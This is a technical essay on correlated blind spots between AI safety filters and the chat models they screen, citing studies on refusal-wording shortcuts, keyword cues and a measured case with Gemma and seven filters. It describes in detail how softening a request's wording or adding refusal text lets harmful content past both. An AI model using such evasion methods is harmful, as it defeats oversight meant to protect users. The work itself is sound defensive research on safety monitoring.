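| False-positive rate on the test | 2% | 2% |
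| Joint misses on the test | 100 | about 2 |
| Joint misses in 5,000 real harmful requests | 1,500 | about 30 |
| Test accuracy if the labels follow wording | 100% | about 96% |

The last row shows the case where the annotator also went by wording. Filter A then agrees with every label. Filter B agrees with a label when both are right about intent or both are wrong, which happens in 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or 96.1%, of cases. A developer choosing by score would pick A. The joint misses also disappear from the count, because the 100 mild harmful prompts are now labeled "harmless", so the filter and the model both count as correct on them.

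A held-out test is strictly unable to reveal a shared shortcut only where the cue and the recorded label coincide. With correct labels, the test in this example contains 100 joint misses. A developer could find them by running the filter and the model on the same prompts and counting the ones that get past both, but developers rarely do this. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, notes that evaluators score filters by recall, AUC and similar measures without asking whether the protected model would have answered. A small test may contain no joint misses at all. With 100 harmful prompts, filter A is expected to have two, and there is a 13% chance of none.

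### What separate scores leave open

Separate miss rates do not determine how often both systems fail together. In the 10,000-prompt example, rates of 2% each are compatible with anything from 0 to 100 joint misses. The range can be much wider with more layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, this happens one time in ten, and nine of the safeguards add no protection.

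The missing quantity is the correlation between the failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two safeguards that receive the same input:

joint failure rate = p·q + ρ · √( p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) )

Here p and q are the two failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between two indicators, one per safeguard, that equal 1 when the safeguard fails and 0 when it works. The joint failure rate is 2% for filter A and the model, where ρ is 1, and 0.04% (2 prompts in 5,000) for filter B and the model, where ρ is 0.

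This correlation is undefined if either system makes no mistakes on the sample. ρ is the joint failure rate minus p·q, divided by the square root in the formula. If the model refuses every harmful test prompt, q and the joint failure rate are both 0, so ρ becomes 0/0. Filters A and B then look equally good beside the model, because neither has any joint misses with it. Alotaibi and Ahmed write that this kind of analysis is informative where defences are weak and uninformative where they are strong.

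A test with only a few failures is hardly more informative than one with none. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times on a guard model in front of Llama 2, using 100 harmful requests, and the guard let through about 1% of them. To see whether the same requests got through each time, they correlated the results of each pair of runs and got −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704. These values would result if the runs let through one, one and two requests, with one request appearing in two of the runs. A single shared request is enough to move the correlation from roughly zero to 0.7.

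Developers of a model that nearly always refuses face the same difficulty when they choose a filter for it. Suppose the model answers ten of 5,000 harmful test prompts, and the filter catches all ten. By Carter and Woolson's formula, the filter could still be missing up to 26% of the harmful requests that the model answers. The ten prompts also come from P, so they may not resemble the requests that the model would answer in use. A better test would start with a deliberate search for a large set of harmful requests that the model answers.

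### More data, another network, cleaner labels, cross-validation

A larger corpus drawn from P helps if P contains exceptions to the shortcut and they are labeled correctly. In the example, a perfect judge of intent would score 100% and filter A 98%, and a filter trained on more exceptions is more likely to learn to use more than wording. If P contains no exceptions, a corpus drawn from it won't either, whatever its size.

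Even a corpus with plenty of exceptions may not be enough to determine which feature to trust. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two yes-or-no features and a label, in a corpus that mixes two sources in equal parts. In one world, the first feature is stable, agreeing with the label 75% of the time in both sources, while the second agrees 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. In another world, the second feature is stable, agreeing 85% of the time in both sources, while the first agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. In both worlds, the first feature agrees with the label in 75% of the mixture and the second in 85%, and each combination of features and label is as common in one world as in the other. Someone who has the mixture but no record of each example's source can't tell which world produced it. Lin and colleagues prove that, for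 any such mixture, another process with different stable features could have produced the same data.

One experiment used two datasets of coloured handwritten digits. The stable feature was the digit's shape in one and its colour in the other. In the final test, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training scored 14.5% when shape was stable and 80.1% when colour was. A method that tries to infer each example's source scored 67.2% and 17.8%, and a method with the true sources scored 66.4% and 84.7%. The last method succeeded on both because it was given the source of each example, information that the mixture lacks and that more pictures from the same mixture would not have supplied.

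The second proposal is to build the filter on a different kind of network from the screened model. The filter may well then learn a different cue, but a random split cannot confirm this, since the proof above applies to any two filters, whatever their design. No design has the right preferences for every task, either. Teney and colleagues point out that a network for recognising birds should attend to shape and ignore the background, whereas for traffic signs it makes sense to prioritise colour. The right choice depends on knowledge about the task, and they argue that it cannot emerge just from scaling up data and networks. In Karne's tests, text classifiers and probes of several designs had the same blind spot.

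Cleaner labels help where annotators judged texts by wording rather than intent. Correcting 200 of the 10,000 labels in the example would lower filter A's score from 100% to 98% and make its joint misses countable. If 2% of labels are wrong, someone who rereads 150 random texts and judges them by intent has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label. A second annotator who also goes by wording will agree with the first every time, so high agreement between annotators does not show that the labels are good. If every mild request in the corpus really is harmless, the labels are already correct and relabelling changes nothing.

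In cross-validation, a developer cuts the corpus into, say, five random parts, trains the filter five times with a different part left out each time, and averages the five scores. Each part is still a random sample from P. If the 10,000 prompts are the corpus, each part contains about 20 mild harmful requests, and a filter that follows wording scores about 98% in every round. Averaging these scores only makes the estimate of accuracy on P more precise. The advantage of cross-validation is that every prompt gets a verdict from a filter that did not train on it, so the developer can search the whole corpus for joint misses rather than a tenth of it.

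### Why accuracy elsewhere needs an assumption

All four remedies use only labelled data from the corpus. Companies also have real traffic, usually in huge amounts and without labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that adding this traffic is still not enough to determine a classifier's accuracy on it. Suppose a tester knows the corpus distribution perfectly, labels included, and knows exactly how common every text is in real traffic. If the classifier can be any classifier, the tester can work out its accuracy on the traffic only if some assumption about how the corpus and the traffic differ already fixes the chance of each label for each text. Without such an assumption, the same verdicts can be right under one possible labelling of the traffic and wrong under another.

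In the 10,000-prompt example, half of the test prompts are mild. Suppose the developer sorts real traffic by wording and finds that 64% of requests are mild. One possible explanation is that only 35% of real requests are harmful and people word requests as they did in the corpus, in which case filter A's error rate is 2%. Another is that half of the requests are harmful, as in the test, but 30% of those are mild, in which case its error rate is 16%. Filter A flags 36% of the traffic in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from its verdicts which explanation is right.

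The calculation works under some assumptions. The most common is covariate shift, where the mix of texts changes but the chance that a given text is harmful does not. A tester can then weight each test prompt by how much more common its kind is in the traffic than in the test. If mild prompts make up 2% of harmful test prompts and 30% of real harmful requests, each of the 100 mild harmful test prompts counts 15 times. Filter A's 100 misses become 1,500 out of 5,000, which gives the correct miss rate of 30%.

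Reweighting works only if every kind of text in the traffic also occurs in the corpus. If the corpus had no mild harmful requests, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. Even when reweighting works, the estimate for filter A rests on only 100 prompts. To set the weights, the tester also needs a way to recognise that mild harmful texts have become more common, and a system that could do this reliably would already be a better filter than A.

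Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*) reached similar conclusions about training a classifier for new data without any labels from it. They studied three assumptions: that the unlabelled inputs look similar in the old and new data, that some classifier of the chosen type does well on both, and covariate shift. If either of the first two fails, the other two do not guarantee success. A corpus of blunt requests and traffic full of mild ones may well satisfy the last two. A filter that recognised intent would do well in both places, and covariate shift can hold because a text's harmfulness need not depend on where it appears. But the texts are not similar, so success isn't guaranteed. Ben David and colleagues also found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting helps a great deal in one and does serious damage in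 the other.

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that much stronger assumptions may still leave a learner needing an impractical amount of data. In their setting, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains, the learner knows so much in advance that a single labelled example from the new distribution would be enough to choose a perfect classifier. Without that label, the learner cannot be sure of succeeding if the labelled corpus examples and unlabelled new ones together number fewer than

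√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| )

where |X| is the number of possible inputs, ε is the error the learner may make and δ is the chance of failure it may run. With both set at 5% and a trillion possible inputs, that comes to almost 900,000 examples. This is a worst case, and real text has regularities that a learner can exploit. Still, the contrast between one labelled example and 900,000 others suggests where a company should spend its effort. In the example above, ten correctly labelled harmful requests from real traffic would have a 97% chance of including one that filter A misses. The difficulty lies in finding them, because harmful requests are rare and the ones that matter are among those the filter passed.

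### Estimates that state their assumptions

Researchers have since looked for assumptions weak enough to be useful. Garg and colleagues use a classifier's confidence to estimate its error rate on new, unlabelled texts. On held-out corpus data, they find the confidence threshold at which the share of texts below it equals the classifier's error rate. Their estimate is the share of new texts below that threshold. Across many image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It would probably fail for a shortcut like filter A's, because A is as confident that a mild harmful request is harmless as it is about any other mild request. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like every other, must fail on some shifts.

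In another approach, from *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the algorithm receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from the new one. It either returns a classifier with a guarantee about its error on the new data or rejects the task because the two distributions differ too much. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends this to neural networks. The guarantee is relative to the lowest combined error that a single classifier could achieve on both distributions, which can't be measured without labels from the new one. For a filter, a rejection would still be useful as a warning that the held-out score no longer applies.

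In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) try to bound a filter's error on new traffic. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the filter on the corpus and disagree with it as much as possible on the traffic. If a critic that fits the corpus equally well can contradict the filter on 30% of the traffic, the filter might be wrong about that 30%. Adding the critic's extra disagreement on the traffic, compared with the corpus, to the filter's held-out error, with an allowance for sample size, gives an upper limit on the filter's error on the traffic. The limits held across a wide range of benchmarks and were tight enough to be informative.

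The "almost" in the title refers to an assumption, which *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) spells out. From corpus to traffic, the best possible critic's disagreement with the filter must increase by at least as much as the true labels' disagreement with it does. *ODD* (2025) refines the method by accounting for how much the two distributions overlap, but it still needs an assumption about the true labels. A shared shortcut could break the assumption. Suppose the critic uses the same pretrained network as the filter and the screened model, and that network represents mild harmful requests almost exactly as it represents mild harmless ones. The critic has to agree with the filter that mild harmless requests in the corpus are safe, so it can't disagree with the filter about the mild harmful ones in the traffic. The limit would then be too low for exactly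 the requests that the filter passes and the model answers.

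## How safety corpora teach filter and model the same shortcut

A safety filter and the model it screens can share a shortcut only if some cue in their training data nearly always agrees with the label and both learn that cue instead of harmful intent. The way developers build safety corpora often produces such a cue. Both systems may learn it because developers reuse the same prompts for both, one language model wrote or labelled the data for both, or both started from the same pretrained network. Neural networks also tend to learn the easier of two equally predictive cues, so the filter and model can learn the same shortcut even without any of these links.

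### Refusals in the training data

A filter that checks responses has to learn from both harmless and harmful answers to harmful requests. Developers often get the harmless answers from a language model with safety training, which mostly refuses, and the harmful ones from a model without that training. Refusal wording then appears almost only in answers labeled "unharmful", although one answer can contain both a refusal and harmful content.

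In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted these combinations in WildGuardMix and GR-Train, the training data for the filters WildGuard and GuardReasoner. They included only answers to harmful prompts.

| Answer | Label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses | Harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies | Unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
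| Complies | Harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A rule that labels every refusal unharmful and every other answer harmful would be right on 89% of these answers in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train.

To test whether filters had learned something like this rule, Feng and colleagues added a short refusal to each of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest, the test set that accompanies WildGuardMix, and left the harmful content unchanged. They tried three refusals and counted a response if at least one changed the filter's verdict from harmful to unharmful. They used three neutral sentences as a control. The last column gives each filter's score on the unedited test as F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful.

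| Filter | Training data | Changed by refusal wording | Changed by control text | F1, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% | 75.9 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% | 78.4 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% | 79.3 |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% | 74.0 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% | 73.4 |

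WildGuard had caught 67% of the unedited responses, so the refusal wording undid more than half of its detections. The ordinary test does not reveal this. The three most affected filters have the three highest F1 scores, so a developer choosing by score would prefer any of them to the two that refusal wording hardly affects.

Those two were trained on Aegis 2.0, a corpus from NVIDIA. Its developers had added 5,200 synthetic safe answers that explain a danger, suggest an alternative or redirect the conversation, so that the safe answers would include more than plain refusals. The filters also differ in their base models and other training data, so the comparison doesn't prove that the added answers made the difference. Four filters from Meta and Alibaba, whose training data are not public, changed their verdicts on 6% to 18% of responses, compared with 4% to 5% for the control text.

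A random test split can't reveal the problem because it has the same combinations as the training data. A tenth of the WildGuardMix answers would include about 1,065 refusals, all labelled unharmful, and a filter that labels every refusal unharmful would get them all right. A tenth of the GR-Train answers would include about 11 refusals labelled harmful among some 4,300 answers. Missing all 11 would lower accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point.

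Feng and colleagues also switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the internal components of seven filters, choosing those that carried the shortcut. The average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while average F1 on the unedited test went from 75.3 to 75.0. The filters therefore score almost the same with or without most of the shortcut, which points to underspecification rather than structural failure. But the researchers had to know the cue already to choose the components.

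The researchers added the refusals to the responses, so the experiment does not show how often joint misses arise this way. A real joint miss would require the screened model to say it refuses but comply anyway. The 114 examples in GR-Train suggest that models occasionally do this.

### Words that predict the label

Request filters have a similar problem with vocabulary. In WildGuard's training data, harmless prompts are typically questions and harmful ones are typically commands, a pattern that Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, trace to the language models that wrote many of the examples. To find the words most closely tied to a label, they calculated for each word w and label y

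LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Local mutual information is high for words that are both common and much more frequent under one label than the other.

Tasawong and colleagues then gave filters meaningless lists of words typical of harmful prompts. WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard flagged more of these lists as the lists got longer, which did not happen with random words. The researchers also added words typical of harmless prompts to 683 harmful ones. This raised the number that NemoGuard passed from about 40 to 135, and for WildGuard from about 5 to 20. NemoGuard comes from the Aegis 2.0 project, whose corpus seems to protect filters against refusal wording but did not protect this one against keywords.

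WildGuard does not rely on keywords alone, though. In the harmful questions of XSTest, 36% of the words are typical of WildGuard's harmless training prompts and only 14% are typical of its harmful ones. A filter that only counted words would pass nearly all of these questions, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them. Keywords are also somewhat informative. When Tasawong and colleagues subtracted the estimated effect of the harmful words from WildGuard's output, its average precision over six benchmarks rose from 69% to 75%, but its recall fell from 94% to 86%.

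Probes, which take the screened model's activations as input, may depend on words even more. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUC of several probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed keywords. The probes now ranked most harmful prompts below harmless ones. A probe that had only lost its cue would have an AUC near 0.5, so the removal must also have changed the text in some other way that reversed the rankings.

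Some filters react to the form of an attack instead of its vocabulary. In early 2025, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reported that several commercial filters flagged any question in a known attack format, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, and often passed harmful questions that a user asked directly. Some of these filters were built to detect attack formats, so their behavior is partly intended.

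### Shortcuts in the screened model

Safety training can leave the screened model with similar habits. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They followed one model through reinforcement learning, in which it earned rewards for safe answers, and saw three phases:

- Over the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly, and so did refusals of harmless requests. The model became much safer with its chat template than without it. A chat template is the set of markers that show a model where each turn of a conversation begins, and it surrounds nearly every example in safety training.
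- From step 40 to step 100, the difference between answers with and without the template shrank, but refusals of harmless requests kept rising. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had moved on to sensitive words.
- After step 100, the reward was close to its maximum, and little was left to push the model towards a better rule.

The account of what the model learned in each phase is inferred from a few curves, but the results of a remedy that Liu and colleagues tested support it. They added harmless requests containing the sensitive words and trained the model to make the same decision with the template hidden. On models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, this cut refusals of harmless requests by more than 58% and the loss of safety without the template by up to 72%.

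Another kind of safety training teaches models to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a document or web page the model reads. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time. After training with StruQ, a defence against injections, it refused the second question 90% of the time and the first 6%, probably because the attacks in such training data usually come late in the prompt. Inserting one word typical of attacks into a harmless prompt raised false refusals by up to 50%, whereas random technical terms had no such effect.

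Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, found the same pattern in agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. On a set of difficult attacks and harmless technical texts, an undefended Llama 3 refused 83% of the attacks and none of the harmless texts. One defended version refused 37% of the attacks and 71% of the harmless texts, and another refused 27% and 25%. These results fit a reliance on keywords, which would make a model miss attacks that lack the usual words and refuse harmless texts that contain them. But some of the damage was more general, since the version trained with StruQ produced an invalid first action on 69% of harmless tasks, before it had read any outside text.

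### Shared prompts, shared authors and shared pretraining

Sensitive words, and blunt wording in general, are therefore plausible cues for both filter and model. Whether a particular filter and the model it screens learn the same cue depends partly on how much of their training they share. Meta's Llama Guard 3 shares a lot with the models it protects. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta fine-tuned the filter from its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reused data collected for the Llama 3 models' safety training, and used Llama 3 to help with labelling.

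Reports from other developers show the same prompts being used to train both filters and models. Aegis 2.0, which NVIDIA uses for its filters, also supplied prompts for the safety training of *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) and, through another model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). This overlap is limited because the two models had only about 2,000 and 4,000 safety examples. Overlap also occurs across companies. *TRACE* (2026) lists HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that Anthropic released for training assistants, as a source for both Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma.

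The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes WildGuardMix, also used prompts from it to train a language model. For *Tulu 3* (2024), its researchers kept the prompts and had GPT-4o write new answers. Without safety data of this kind, the average safety score of the smaller version fell from 93.1 to 74.7. To reduce overlap with their tests, the researchers looked for runs of eight matching tokens and removed 1.1% of WildGuardMix. This removes near-copies of test items but leaves any cue that the remaining prompts share with the test. They also tried comparing texts by meaning, but found it hard to separate paraphrases from texts that were merely similar in distribution.

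Tulu 3 also shows how one family of language models can shape both a filter and the model it screens. According to *Trust The Typical* (2026), GPT-4 labelled the training part of WildGuardMix, while people labelled the test part. Suppose GPT models tend to mistake a certain kind of politely worded harmful request for a harmless one. A filter trained on GPT-4's labels would learn to pass such requests, and a language model trained on GPT-4o's answers would learn to answer them. The human test labels could expose the error, but only if the test contains such requests.

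A filter can also influence the model directly. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA ran the safety-training responses through a content-safety classifier and discarded those it flagged. Harmful responses that the classifier misses stay in the training data, and the model learns to give similar ones. If the same classifier later screens the model, it will probably miss them again. A model can also influence a filter. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a filter trained partly on refusals that NVIDIA generated synthetically, so any phrasing the generator repeats can become a cue for the filter.

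Shared pretraining is the hardest link between filter and model to avoid, because few organisations pretrain a network just to make a filter. Among the filters listed in *TRACE*, ShieldGemma starts from Gemma 2, Qwen3Guard from Qwen 3, and the public version of OpenAI's safeguard model from gpt-oss, all of which are also families of chat models. This matters because reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

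Some developers try to counter these cues. Cohere's *Command A* report (2025) identifies apologies in refusals as a common artefact of safety data and describes rewriting responses to avoid them. Cohere also added harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary and structure.

### Why training favours the easier cue

When a surface cue and harmful intent predict a corpus's labels equally well, a network could learn either or both. Networks often learn only the simpler one, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated an extreme form of it with artificial data. Each data point had several coordinates, any one of which was enough to tell two classes apart. One cut separated the classes on the simple coordinate, but each of the others required four cuts because the classes alternated in five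 bands.

Shuffling the values of the simple coordinate across the test points, which broke its link with the class, reduced accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. Shuffling all the other coordinates instead made no difference, so the networks had not used them. In a version with pictures, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck, and the networks used only the digit. They relied on the simple feature even when it was less reliable than the complex ones. Combining several separately trained networks did not reliably help, so a second classifier may not have learned anything different from the first.

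How classifiers learn helps explain this. A common loss for a single example is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. Each example pushes the weights with a strength proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ). At the start, m is 0 and the push is 0.5. Once the easy cue has raised m to 5, the push is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker, which leaves little to teach the network anything harder. This effect is known as gradient starvation, and Liu and colleagues liken the last phase of their training run to it. An example on which the cue is wrong still pushes hard, with a strength of 0.99 if m is −5. If 2% of examples are such exceptions and the rest have m = 5, the exceptions account for about three quarters of the total push.

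*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the bias in terms of data compression. A learner behaves as if it had to send someone the labels in as few bits as possible, by first describing a rule and then listing the rule's errors. A more complicated rule is worth describing only if it shortens the list of errors by more bits than it adds to the description. For example, if a cue is right 98% of the time, listing its errors takes about 0.14 bits per example. A rule based on intent that made no errors but took 10,000 more bits to describe would give a shorter total message after about 71,000 examples. If the cue is always right, the rule based on intent never gives a shorter message, however large the corpus.

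In their experiments, neural networks moved from simple to complex features along the path this theory predicts. Their data was partly artificial, and Shah and colleagues used entirely constructed datasets. Filters and chat models start from pretrained networks, which already represent many complicated features of language, so intent may be easier for them to learn than for a new network. But if two systems start from the same pretrained network, the same features will probably be easy for both to learn.

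### Agreement on wrong answers

Language models make similar mistakes in general. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions and calculated how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
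|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On HuggingFace, other things being equal, models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was about 5 points higher on HuggingFace and more than 13 points higher on Helm.

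Kim and colleagues mention evidence that different language models develop similar internal representations, which could be one reason stronger models share more mistakes. Another may be that the kind of mistake changes as models improve. A weak model gets many questions wrong by something close to guessing, and guesses rarely match. A strong model's remaining mistakes are more likely to involve a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key, and other strong models will choose the same option.

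Two models can choose the same wrong option for different reasons, so shared errors of this kind are not evidence of a shared cue. The measure is also uninformative for a filter and the model it screens, because two systems with only two possible verdicts always agree when both are wrong.

A strong link between a cue and a filter's verdicts can overstate how much the filter depends on the cue. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) distinguishes cues that predict the labels, cues that correlate with a filter's verdicts, and cues that change the verdicts when altered. It examines a benchmark for filters that approve or block agents' actions, in which a marker surrounds text from untrusted sources. Among safe actions, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked those with the marker 74 percentage points more often than those without it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger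 then reworded the marker in 64 cases, keeping the text inside it. Blocking fell by only 8 points, and GPT-5.6 Luna's average blocking rate did not change under the same rewording. Most of the 74 points must therefore have come from something other than the marker's wording, such as its meaning or the text around it.

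## A measured case: filter and model both read blunt wording as harm

A researcher can test whether two systems share a shortcut by changing the suspected cue, keeping the rest of the input's meaning fixed, and recording how both respond. Karne did this for blunt wording, with a chat model and seven filters. As the wording of harmful requests softened, the model answered more of them and every filter flagged fewer.

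### Three wordings of 647 requests

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks: 193 from Aegis 2.0, 168 from HarmBench and 286 from StrongREJECT. Each request has three versions. The indirect version implies its aim, the direct version states it plainly in neutral words, and the blunt version spells it out with nothing softened. The original was kept as the version for its level, and a language model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the other two. Of the originals, 335 were blunt, 298 direct and only 14 (2%) indirect, so mild wording is about as rare in these benchmarks as in the 10,000-prompt example above.

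Two model judges scored each version's explicitness from 1 to 10 and checked that it still asked for the same thing. Karne kept a set of three only if both judges confirmed the intent and the average score rose by at least two points at each step from indirect to direct to blunt. Two people then examined 100 of the sets. They found the intent unchanged in 97% and 100%, and picked out the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they put all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, mostly because they rated the direct version more explicit than the blunt one. The difference between indirect wording and the other two is therefore much better supported than the difference between direct and blunt.

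The versions also differ in length, with a median of 46 tokens for indirect requests, 20 for direct and 32 for blunt. Length alone doesn't explain the results, because the filters flag more requests at each step from indirect to direct to blunt, while length falls and then rises.

The set leaves out some of the requests that matter most to companies. Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67, including 29, mostly about biology, that Opus refused to rewrite.

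The screened model was Google's Gemma-4-31B, which responded to each version eight times. Karne counted a version as answered if a model judge found usable harmful help in at least one response, so a user who asked only once would succeed less often than the counts suggest. However, two people who relabelled 300 responses found compliance in many that the judge had called evasive.

Four of the filters read only the text: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. The other three read Gemma's activations. Two are probes, one linear and one that learns which tokens to weight most. The third, Latent Guard, scores a request by whether its activations are closer to the average for 100 harmful prompts or for 100 harmless ones. Karne set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and kept that threshold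 for all three levels.

### What the model answers and the filters pass

Gemma answered 340 of the requests in indirect wording, 71 in direct wording and 12 in blunt wording. This was expected, because *Intent Laundering* (2026) had already reported that models answer most requests from two benchmarks once the alarming language is removed. The new result is how the filters handled the same requests. Gemma answered 344 of them in a softer wording but never in the blunt one. The last column of the table counts each filter's joint misses, which are the requests among these 344 that the filter passed in a wording Gemma answered.

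| Filter | Recall, indirect requests Gemma refused | Recall, indirect requests Gemma answered | AUC: indirect, direct, blunt | Joint misses among the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 0.70, 0.94, 0.99 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 0.85, 0.99, 1.00 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 0.96, 0.99, 1.00 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 0.86, 0.95, 0.96 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 0.91, 0.98, 1.00 | 270 |
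| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 0.92, 0.99, 1.00 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 0.83, 0.95, 0.98 | 261 |

At the indirect level, the text filters caught a larger share of the requests Gemma refused than of those it answered. The ratio ranged from 1.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard to 6.4 for Llama Guard 3, and it was about 3 for the filters that read activations. The filters therefore had lower recall on the requests Gemma answered, which are the only ones where a filter can make a difference.

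By Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula, the correlation at the indirect level between a filter missing a request and Gemma answering it is about 0.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard, 0.2 for WildGuard, 0.3 for Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, and 0.4 to 0.5 for the three filters that read activations. These correlations understate the effect of wording because they cover only indirect requests. Across all three levels, Gemma answered 423 of 1,941 versions. Qwen3Guard missed about 277 of those 423, compared with about 103 expected if their failures were independent.

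### Why the ordinary score looks fine

All seven filters had an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00 on direct and blunt requests, and 98% of the benchmarks' original requests are direct or blunt. If the filters treat the originals like the rewrites at the same level, Qwen3Guard would catch about 93% of the originals and Llama Guard 3 about 84%, which would be respectable scores in a published comparison. But Gemma answered only 60 of the 647 originals in any of its eight attempts, so more than nine tenths of the requests used to calculate such a score would have gone unanswered even without a filter.

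The ordinary score can also rank filters in the wrong order. At a 1% false-positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 76% of blunt requests and the other three text filters caught 94% to 99%, yet gpt-oss-safeguard had the fewest joint misses with Gemma. Its flag rate also changed least with wording, possibly because it uses a written policy. Its exact figures are uncertain because its scores cluster so close to the maximum that numerical noise determines some verdicts, and Karne had to take a majority vote over three runs.

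A filter can have a high AUC and still pass many indirect requests. WildGuard's AUC was 0.96, yet about half of the 344 requests got through it. An indirect request that scores above 95% of ordinary prompts contributes to a high AUC, but it falls below a threshold that only 1% of ordinary prompts reach. When Karne lowered the thresholds until each filter flagged 10% of ordinary prompts, WildGuard had 39 joint misses, while Llama Guard 3 still had 272. Lowering WildGuard's threshold can therefore catch many more of these requests, but it also blocks ten times as many harmless ones.

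### Are the softer requests simply milder?

Karne checked whether Gemma answers indirect requests because they ask for less, in which case the filters would be right to pass them. Two automatic graders compared Gemma's answers with the original requests, not the softened ones, and both rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests (86%). Two people judged 200 of the answers and found that nearly all gave the person what the original request had asked for in a usable form. For up to 47 requests, the softer wording may have led to a less harmful answer. Even if Qwen3Guard had passed all 47, it would still have let through about 200 requests that drew harmful answers.

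This shows that the answers are harmful, but not that everyone who words a request indirectly means harm. Some people who ask about a crime in a roundabout way are curious or writing a novel, and a filter that blocked all such requests would stop them too. The right verdict on an indirect request is therefore less certain than on a blunt one, even when both could lead to the same answer.

Differences in severity could also lower recall on answered requests, whatever the wording, because at any one level Gemma answers and refuses different requests. It may answer the less serious ones while the filters flag the more serious ones. Karne divided the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. The four text filters together had higher recall on refused requests in every category, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.9. Single filters showed the same pattern in 28 of the 32 combinations of filter and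 category. Severity can still vary within a category, but it can't explain the 344 requests that Gemma refused in one wording and answered in another.

Results were similar when the screened model was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. It answered 482 indirect requests, 114 direct ones and 27 blunt ones. Of the 470 requests that it answered only in softer wording, the best text filter passed 195 and the worst passed 422. The ratio of recall on refused requests to recall on answered requests was generally smaller than with Gemma. For gpt-oss-safeguard at the indirect level, it was 1.0, meaning there was no gap.

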